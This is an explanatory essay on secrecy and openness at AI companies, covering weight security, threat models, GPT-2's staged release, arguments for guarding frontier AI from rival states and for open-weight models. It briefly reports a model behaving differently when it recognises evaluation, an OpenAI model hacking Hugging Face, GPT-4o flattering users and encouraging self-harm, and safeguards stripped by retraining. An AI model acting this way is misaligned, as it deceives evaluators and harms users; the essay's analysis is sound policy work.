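# Secrecy and openness in AI companies: security against rival states and the publication of safety research

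## What AI companies keep secret, and from whom

AI companies hold information that competitors would like to copy and foreign governments might steal, and criminals could use some of it. Researchers, regulators and ordinary users need some of the same information to judge whether the products are safe. People who argue about secrecy in AI often have different information and different recipients in mind, so it helps to separate these first.

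The dispute centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models closed, while several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, publish strong models for anyone to download, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook, has done both.

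### Five kinds of information

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it without the company that made it knowing. Companies that keep their weights private have customers send requests to their servers through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). Models whose weights are posted for download are called open-weight models.

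Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They take up far less space than the weights, and an employee can leave with some of them memorized. Meta claimed in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that nine months of rebuilding its training methods let it match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. It named the areas it had improved (the model's architecture, the optimization, and the choice of data) but did not disclose how it had improved them. If the claim is true, a competitor using the older methods could get roughly ten times as much out of its existing chips by learning the new ones.

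Model outputs leave the company every time a customer uses the product. Developers can train one model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation, which copies abilities without access to the weights. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta's small Muse Glimmer models learned from its larger Muse Spark in this way. A competitor can try the same with the answers it gets as a paying customer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more useful than the answer alone, both to a competitor copying the model and to a safety researcher who wants to see how the model reached its answer. A company can show it in full, show a summary or hide it.

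Companies also have findings about dangers and flaws, including what a model could help a malicious user do, how it behaves under test, and which jailbreaks work on it (ways of getting it to answer requests its safeguards should block). Meta published one such finding when it launched Muse Spark. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had found that the model recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed, and that it sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. That finding is useful to anyone who relies on safety tests. Publishing a working jailbreak is riskier, because attackers can also use it until the company fixes the flaw.

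The last kind of secret concerns the company's own conduct: its accidents, its internal use of unreleased models, and the state of its security. Outsiders learn of some accidents because they are directly affected. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was able to tell the public how it had defended itself against an OpenAI model that hacked it, as The Straits Times recounted. Outsiders can't give such an account when something goes wrong inside a company's own network.

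### Three audiences

Competitors mainly want training methods and outputs they can distil, because these save them money or time. A foreign state may want the same things for its own firms. It may also want the weights, so that it can run the model without the safeguards, and it can exploit known weaknesses in models that another government relies on. The public and its regulators need to know what can go wrong, whether the company tested for it, and whether the company's account of itself is true. They seldom need the weights or the details of training methods.

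These three groups overlap. When a company publishes something, all of them can read it, and a foreign competitor may share what it learns with its own government, willingly or not. But a company can tell a regulator something in confidence, so calling information secret is incomplete without saying who it is kept from.

### Threat modelling, with one weight file

A threat model is a description of what a company wants to protect, who might attack it, and what means those attackers have. Security engineers build one in steps, which can be shown using a single weight file as an example.

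The first thing AI companies keep secret is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) puts the model at 816 billion parameters, which here means weights. At one byte per weight, the file is about 816 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive or in the combined memory of two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. Meta's launch post for the first Muse Spark described three protections against dangerous requests: Meta filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse, and put guardrails in the system around the model. A thief who stole only the weights in September 2026, when Meta still kept them private, would have escaped the system's guardrails and could have tried to undo the refusal training by training the model further.

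An employee leaving for a competitor, a criminal gang and an intelligence service differ in money, patience and what they could do with a stolen model. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, open-weight models can take significant computing resources and expertise to run at scale. The same is true of stolen models, so a state with its own data centres gains more from the theft than a lone thief does.

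How the file could be stolen depends on the attacker. An intruder with a stolen password could send it out over the network, which would take less than two hours at one gigabit a second. A better-equipped attacker could bribe an engineer or plant malicious code with a supplier. Someone could also carry the file out on a disk.

Finally, defences have drawbacks. Suppose the company caps the outgoing line from the machines that hold the file at one megabit a second. The same copy now takes about 75 days, which leaves time to notice. But the cap also delays every engineer with a legitimate reason to move a large file, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying a copy out on a disk in a bag. Searches and shorter access lists make that harder, but they also cost money and slow research. A company that fears only competitors can make do with fairly modest defences, because a competitor caught with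 stolen weights faces a lawsuit. One that fears an intelligence service has to spend much more, which is why RAND, an American research institute, grades protection for weights on five levels according to the attacker.

A company may decide that a model's weights are not worth guarding. On 15 October 2026 Meta released a model's weights to the public, after extra safety training that it said it had added because the weights would be open. Later security measures cannot recover the copies that people have downloaded.

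### Security, profit and scrutiny

If a company declines to publish how it assembled its training data, foreign states and competitors cannot copy the method, and a novelist who suspects that the company trained on her books without permission cannot find out. The company can truthfully say that secrecy stops foreign states from copying the method, even if it cares mostly about stopping competitors or keeping authors from finding out. Outsiders cannot tell its motive from the secrecy alone.

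A threat model can help outsiders judge whether a company's secrecy is justified, because it requires the company to name an adversary. A company that fears theft by a foreign state can still brief a regulator in private, so it needs a further reason to refuse, such as doubt that the regulator can keep a secret. Fear of a competitor is not by itself a good reason to hide an accident. Naming the adversary exposes careless appeals to "security", but it doesn't settle every case, because a full accident report may reveal how a system works.

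### How the norms moved

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and promised to be open. In its founding announcement, it strongly encouraged researchers to publish their work "as papers, blog posts, or code" and said it would share any patents with the world. The founders said that without a need to earn a return, OpenAI could aim to benefit humanity as a whole. In an early mission statement, written when it had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, OpenAI promised not to "keep information private for private benefit", but in the same sentence it said it expected to create formal processes for keeping some things private in the long term. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share safety research.

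The first real trial came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages. The company withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code. It released a technical paper and a much smaller model, 8% of the full size by MIT Technology Review's count. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

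Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that language researchers had reacted largely negatively to OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-2, and that some saw no reason for it except publicity.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full version in November. According to OpenAI's full report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the pauses left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. At the May stage, OpenAI in effect used a threat model. It considered how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human work this still took, how soon others would replicate the model, what signs of real use OpenAI could find, and how much demand there was for good purposes.

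By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, as part of an effort to coordinate on safety. It said in a footnote that such conversations were difficult because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems, and because nobody knew whom to approach at other organisations.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by adapting GPT-2 to generate propaganda for four extremist positions, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten, and the scores rose from 6.07 for the May model to 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full model. The last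 increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI also published a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but acknowledged that the detector would help some people evade detection.

The lack of observed misuse proves little. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unseen. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats, and it was assessing its own policy. The replications are firmer evidence, and they suggest that withholding a model like GPT-2 delayed access to comparable models by months.

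OpenAI withheld far more about GPT-4 in 2023 than it had about GPT-2 four years earlier. The GPT-2 announcement had included the parameter count and the source of the data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not specify which reason applied to which omission. OpenAI did publish test results and a long account of the risks it foresaw, and it planned to share more technical detail with third parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against openness. Other developers also began to withhold more, and the press later reported tighter limits on publishing at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

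Meta had set itself apart from February 2023 with Llama, a family of open-weight models that outside developers could download and modify. But in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only through its own apps and a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) considered this model more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta hoped to open future versions, but did not explain in its launch post why it kept this one closed.

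In August Meta changed course again and released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. In an accompanying 6,500-word essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones. Nolan suggested that openness also served Meta's own interests, since its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic and it had investors to reassure. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that Zuckerberg still favoured export controls on advanced AI chips to slow China down.

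Meta had also promised in August to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It did so on 15 October, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. But three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced a more capable series, which the company offered through its API.

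## The case for guarding frontier AI from rival states

When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it made them available to every foreign government too. Some writers on AI think releasing a much stronger model this way would be reckless. They want the United States to protect its best models, and the methods for building them, about as closely as it protects the blueprints of its bombers and submarines.

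People who make this case are thinking mostly of future systems, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the mental work people do, and superintelligence, which could do it far better than any person. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China. He was worried about AGI, which he thought was a real possibility within three or four years.

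Some of the people who make this case have money at stake. After OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, he founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University. Dario Amodei, who has warned about espionage, runs Anthropic, and scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that the company's safety narrative reinforces its market position. Their argument could still be right. It has five premises:

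1. The most advanced AI will give whoever holds it decisive military and economic power.
2. Hostile states will try to steal it.
3. Stealing it costs far less than developing it.
4. A thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards.
5. Only a country with a secure lead can afford to be cautious.

All five are claims of fact, and any of them could be false. Current evidence can help test whether states try to steal AI, how much theft saves them, and whether safeguards still work after a theft. The claims about decisive power and about caution are forecasts, so they are harder to test.

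### Decisive power

In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the decisive power of a 20 to 30 year technological lead. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years in AI would match the coalition's lead over Iraq.

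The argument depends on the tenfold speed-up, which nobody has observed in military technology. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown frictions could slow progress, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that his claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. But *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a plausible mechanism. A small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research, because each generation of AI would help build the next. IAPS presents this as one side of an open question.

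Amodei made a similar claim in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said that whoever establishes dominance in AI will have "military and economic dominance everywhere". He was 70 or 80 percent confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about four years, but acknowledged that progress might stop.

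The main objection to the claim is that a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons does not have to take orders from a country with better AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn it. AI that could locate every nuclear submarine might create such a monopoly, and Aschenbrenner expects something like this. But the case for security can hold even if a monopoly is impossible, since governments also guard bomber designs, which will never give anyone control of the world. The possibility of a monopoly matters more for the most drastic proposals, such as moving AI research into a government project.

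The case also assumes that it matters who gets the power. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with automated police and surveillance could never be overthrown. He says he does not know what the right values are, and he favours democracy because it can correct its mistakes. In a 2026 Anthropic post on open-weight models, Amodei ranked powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian states as a greater danger than misuse by criminals or terrorists. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security service. Guarding American weights would not stop China from training such a model, though it would deny China a shortcut.

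### Theft and what it saves

There is good evidence that states have the motive and the skill to steal AI. Aschenbrenner lists past attacks by intelligence agencies and less capable attackers, including hacking iPhones with only a phone number, getting into an atomic weapons programme that had no connection to outside networks, and taking 22 million security-clearance files from the American government. He expects them to try much harder once they see AI as their top priority. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new China-related investigation every 12 hours.

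It is much less clear how often rival states have succeeded in stealing from AI companies. Amodei said in 2025 that he was sure people were trying to steal his industry's secrets and that "they may be succeeding", but he gave no example. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the American consultancy Gladstone AI considered it likely that China and other powers had penetrated the leading labs. Prosecutors have charged a man with taking AI secrets from Google. One known case is compatible with few thefts or many, because successful spies keep their thefts secret.

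A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run without paying for the chips, the electricity or the failed experiments. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying the weights would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access.

Stolen algorithmic insights can also save a lot of money. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and asked the government to help companies protect them. Aschenbrenner roughly estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. A two-year lead in methods would then be worth ten times as many chips, and a four-year lead a hundred times as many. He guessed that American export controls on chips roughly tripled Chinese developers' computing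 costs. On those figures, leaking a single year's methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

The problem with this calculation is that a rival may find the methods without stealing them. Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls by a factor of about four each year. A stolen method therefore loses value quickly, unless the thief keeps stealing or does good research itself.

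Critics have also argued that a stolen recipe is useless without the know-how of the engineers who wrote it. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese firms already know how to train large models, and that someone could explain what they lack, such as the right architecture, in an hour-long phone call. He is probably right that good engineers could use the recipe, but the better they are, the sooner they might have worked it out themselves.

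Aschenbrenner's best historical evidence for secrecy about methods comes from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how much carbon absorbs neutrons and found that graphite would work in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement, got it wrong, and concluded that graphite would not work. The Germans had no published result to check his against, so they pursued heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their bomb project. Withholding one result can matter a great deal, but in this case the effect also depended on Bothe's mistake.

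### Missing safeguards and lost time

A thief who has the weights escapes the company's monitoring and can try to train away the model's refusals. Amodei said in 2025 that without safeguards, a sufficiently capable model could let an unskilled person do things that currently take a PhD in virology, and that the number of people able to do them might rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions. This concern about stolen models assumes that a thief can remove the safeguards, which would be false if developers found ones that survive retraining.

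A large state already employs virologists, so it gains less than a terrorist group would from removing a model's safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore worry less about a superpower stealing the weights of a model that could help build bioweapons than about someone publishing the weights, because terrorists could then use them too and are far more likely to make such weapons.

Aschenbrenner's premise about caution is that a longer lead gives a country more time to check that its systems are safe. A country that is two years ahead can delay a new system by six months for safety checks and still lead by 18 months, while a country that is two months ahead would end up four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects a country with the shorter lead to skip the delay. He thinks the longer lead would also let the United States offer its rivals a deal in which they accept limits on dangerous uses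 and share in the peaceful benefits. Even if he is right, the leader might not use the time for safety, and rivals might not have to race at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such a lead could be secure. They expect a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to sabotage the project, first by spying and quietly corrupting training runs, then if necessary by attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, guarding AI perfectly against China might provoke an attack.

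### Who should guard it, and from whom

These writers agree that frontier AI needs much better protection, but they disagree about who the enemy is and who should be in charge. Amodei's position in the table comes from statements he made in 2025 and 2026, including his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

| | Main adversaries | What security should be | Who develops the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
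| Aschenbrenner | China above all, but also Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists | State-level protection, with government control | A government-led project, with companies as contractors or partners |
| Amodei | China and Russia | Strong security as a requirement, with regular attempts to break in | Companies, with government help against the strongest attackers |
| Arnold | China first, then Russia | Legal duties that increase with a model's risk | Companies, using vetted staff and government-audited data centres |
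| Hendrycks and colleagues | Terrorists and insiders | Company defences, with compulsory break-in tests | Companies, without a Manhattan Project |

Aschenbrenner wants a government project because he thinks no company could withstand an all-out Chinese effort to steal AGI weights. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal them after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project could reduce the probability to single digits. Staff would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, and the data centres would have no outside connections. In *IV. The Project*, he compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Arnold wants similar precautions for the riskiest models but thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

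Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against a superpower implausible. They argue that it would take years and would drive away many of the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. A central facility would also be easy to see by satellite and to attack. They prefer an approach based on arms control. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium, because a government can count and track both, and compare weights to secret weapons information. Because nobody can count the copies of a file, they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with expert-level skill in virology.

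In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force described a voluntary approach. A group of around 40 people from across the industry want to give American labs the option of reaching RAND's highest security level within three years.

Aschenbrenner's argument for accepting slower research in exchange for security is also a reason to make security compulsory. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may lose customers to its competitors, so each company has an incentive to wait for the others. If they all accept it, the country keeps the advantage from research done at 90% of the previous pace, which is better than having everything stolen. This comparison assumes that security causing a 10% slowdown would be effective. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security strong enough to keep out states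 would slow research a lot, including safety research.

Putting the government in charge also creates difficulties. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce computing power to a central project without formally nationalising any company, though experts dispute whether this would be feasible. It also warns that a careless project could damage national security. Fortune reported that in February 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Amodei insisted that he still wanted to defend the country against China and Russia, but the company and the government could not agree on who should control the model.

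### Does the argument license unlimited secrecy?

Because almost any fact about an AI system could be useful to a rival, a company could cite security to hide an accident, and an agency could cite it to classify research that embarrasses the government. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival prioritizes extraordinary measures and makes the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

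Defenders can reply that their premises justify only limited secrecy. The argument about cost applies to information that saves a rival a lot of development work, and the argument about safeguards applies to a working copy of the model. These arguments cover weights and the methods that make models more capable, but not a finding that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, or a report that a company's safeguards failed. Aschenbrenner names only two assets to protect, weights and algorithmic secrets, and thinks perhaps dozens of people at a given lab need the key details of any one breakthrough.

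The other proposals leave room for openness too. Amodei said in the same 2025 interview that Anthropic published all its work on interpretability, research into what happens inside a model, so that others could benefit. By 2026 he wanted companies to report serious safety incidents promptly. Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, Arnold would require transparency and safety tests but keep the weights and new algorithms secret. Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to inspect each other's data centres, possibly using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies with the rules.

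The limit is harder to apply when one method improves both safety and capability. For example, Anthropic trains its models to follow a written set of principles, which could make them both safer and more useful to customers. Arnold's proposal would make the methods for building a high-risk model state secrets, and these could easily include the methods for making it safe. Arnold, who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, would have a White House task force of lab executives, independent computer scientists and security officials decide which models belong in which tier. The executives and officials would have much more reason to fear a leak than to worry that outside researchers never saw a safety result.

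## The case for openness as a source of security

Many computer security researchers distrust secrecy as a way to protect a system. They argue that it hides flaws from people who would report them, while determined attackers find them anyway. Advocates of openness in AI similarly argue that more flaws will be found and fixed in a model open to thousands of outsiders. They also argue that a country whose researchers share their work will outpace one whose researchers can't. If they are right, restricting access to frontier AI as Aschenbrenner proposes could make the United States less safe.

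### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy captured it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later told designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system being used". Modern encryption follows this advice, and anyone can look up the algorithms that protect online banking.

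Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI* that hiding a design can help, because an attacker first has to work out how the system operates. But relying on secrecy is risky. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and publication lets other designers avoid the same mistake. Hall and colleagues do not think a company must disclose every detail, and they cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix it promptly.

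How far the analogy with ciphers supports publishing a model's weights depends on which part of a cipher the weights resemble. They resemble a key in that a company keeps them secret and a thief gains a great deal by copying them. But users can easily replace a key, and a stolen key can't decrypt messages sent after the change. Replacing a model's weights takes more training, and the thief's copy still works.

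Weights also resemble the cipher's mechanism, because they determine what the model does and outsiders can study them for flaws. But an enemy who captures a cipher machine still can't read the messages without the key, whereas someone who copies the weights gets the abilities the company wanted to protect. Weights are therefore more like the messages than like the mechanism or the key.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the defences around a company's model weights, but it gives the company no reason to publish the weights themselves. A data centre's access controls should keep out an intruder who knows how they work. The principle is also hard for refusal training to meet. If someone who obtains the weights can get the model to comply with dangerous requests, the model's safety depends on a secret that the company can't replace once it leaks.

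### The Weapon of Openness

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), who had worked on protecting missile warheads from the heat of re-entry, argued in his essay *The Weapon of Openness* that a democracy gains more from openness than its adversaries do in a long peacetime rivalry over military technology. The title comes from Niels Bohr's remark that secrecy is a dictatorship's best weapon and that openness should be a democracy's. By openness, Kantrowitz meant public access to the information needed for public decisions, and he accepted that this also helps adversaries.

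His main reason is that secret projects are bad at correcting mistakes. People can fix ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone important, but powerful people want to keep "cherished" errors for the sake of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the dispute becomes political, and whoever has more influence tends to win. For example, if the leaders of an AI company have told investors that its safeguards work, an employee who finds that they don't has to persuade those same leaders and can't call on outside experts for support.

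Kantrowitz also thought secrecy corrupts the organisations that use it. A 1982 order from President Reagan forbade officials from classifying information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz read the list as a guide to what officials use secrecy for. He believed corruption takes time to spread, so a new organisation formed in an emergency could use secrecy well for a while, as American scientists did in the Second World War. Szilard's success in keeping the graphite result from Germany fits this exception, so it doesn't refute him.

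Kantrowitz would still have kept some things secret, such as submarine positions and the designs of decoys meant to fool missile defences. He proposed that the government fund open research alongside its classified programmes, by people with no access to the secrets. His example was cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected that a handful of mathematicians publishing openly might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if a few outsiders could find what foreign agencies had missed, they might also find what the NSA had missed. This is the best argument in the essay, because it relies on the NSA's own judgement of what outsiders can do.

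His historical evidence is thin. He pointed out that technology advanced fastest in the open societies of Western Europe and America during the industrial revolution, but those societies differed from others in many ways besides openness. He admitted in a Reason magazine profile, *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, that he needed to know the history of secrecy better to make his case. Critics have replied that the NSA and the big defence contractors worked in secret for decades without any obvious decline. The NSA probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

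Private companies also develop products in secret, and many do it well. Kantrowitz could answer that customers punish their failures, since his doubts were about work exposed neither to public scrutiny nor to the market. That answer only partly covers AI companies, because customers quickly notice when a model writes bad code but are unlikely to notice that it would help someone build a weapon. Secrecy may therefore damage an AI company's products less than Kantrowitz would have expected, while leaving its mistakes about safety uncorrected.

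### Marginal risk

More recent defenders of open models ask the narrower question of how much harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools, which they call the marginal risk. In the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues judged the evidence for this risk quite limited and warned that licensing rules or liability for misuse could hurt open developers disproportionately. With Arvind Narayanan and others, they made the argument again in the journal *Science* in 2024, under the same title.

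An open model can, for example, write spear phishing emails, which are scam emails tailored to the victim. But according to passages quoted in Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn’t improve security*, writing the text is not usually the main obstacle for scammers. Email services, browsers and operating systems stop much of the malware that the emails carry, so improving those defences does more good than restricting open models.

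Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this reasoning into six steps. They applied them to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software:

1. *Name the threat.* The attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or states looking for a way into someone's systems.
2. *Assess the risk without open models.* Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unexpected inputs until it breaks, and free testing kits. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
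3. *Assess the existing defences.* Defenders run similar tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. The owner of a closed model can watch its users, but would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a security engineer's.
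5. *Ask how easily defenders can respond.* Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders can examine their own systems more closely than outsiders can.
6. *State the assumptions.* The assessment assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. It also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

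Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same six steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and there were already victims. The framework can therefore support arguments against open models as well as for them. Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had left steps incomplete, so those studies could not show on their own that open models added risk.

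The framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It can also miss risk that builds up over repeated releases. Each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than those already available, but if ten releases each raise a risk by 5%, the total rises by about 63%. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn about this accumulation and want developers to review the trend as well as each release.

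### Research and power

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Researchers who use a model through an API see only its answers, while those with the weights can examine the calculations behind the answers and alter parts of the model to see what changes. Closed developers also retire old models, after which outside researchers can't repeat experiments on them. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

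But researchers can't trace a bias to its source from a model's weights alone. They also need the training data, which open-weight developers usually keep private. Casper and colleagues add that some major open-weight developers impose legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing.

Supporters also claim a political benefit. The owner of a closed model alone decides what it will do for its users, while people who have a model's weights can change its behaviour and run it without sending private data to the developer. Competition among many models also protects against shared flaws. Kapoor and colleagues compare the danger of such flaws to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected huge numbers of computers because so many used Intel and ARM processors. An open model that becomes popular enough creates a similar danger, since its flaws pass into every product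 built on it.

Open weights also spread power only to a limited extent. They do little about the concentrated market for the chips that the largest models need, and the developer still controls future versions, as when Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed. Still, the developer can't take a released model away from its users if it later changes its prices or its politics, though defenders of secrecy would add that those users may include a dictatorship's police.

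### A release cannot be recalled

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have rolled back gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because existing copies of an open-weight model keep working even if the developer stops distributing it. Casper and colleagues recorded over three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month.

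People who download a model can also remove its safeguards, just as a thief could. Casper and colleagues believe that enough further training will defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that a good safety test result for the original model is therefore weak evidence about altered copies, which nobody has to test before using them.

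Supporters of openness can fairly answer that closed models fail too, since users regularly find jailbreaks, but the owner of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. Open models can't rely on users to install fixes the way open-source software can. People have a reason to install a security patch because it protects them, but a fix that stops a model from helping criminals protects other people, so a criminal will keep the old version.

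The 2026 papers on managing open-weight risk accept this and place most of the safety work before release. Casper and colleagues consider filtering training data among the most promising methods, because later users can't unlock dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. Filtering has worked best for whole fields of technical knowledge, such as weapons-related biology, but a model can still use information that someone supplies later. They also want developers to test models after deliberately trying to remove the safeguards. They read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open models released in 2025 and found such tests reported only for OpenAI's gpt-oss, though other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

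Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in rules that permit them. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and that developers should judge it by the most a well-resourced attacker could get it to do. They sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for no release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through an API, and published the weights last. The scheme's weakness is that the zones depend on an overall judgement with no fixed numbers, so a developer eager to release a model could persuade itself that the model belongs in the green zone.

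Toh and Jain would have an independent body, rather than developers, decide how openly to release each system. The body would place each system in one of three tiers according to its abilities, autonomy, field of use and safety record, with the worst score determining the tier. They favour open weights for teaching models and would allow them for some research models, but would not allow the public to download frontier weights. Vetted researchers could still study frontier models under supervision. However, a national body can't stop a foreign company from releasing a comparable model, in which case the tiers would restrict only the developers who obey them.

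### Models that can hack

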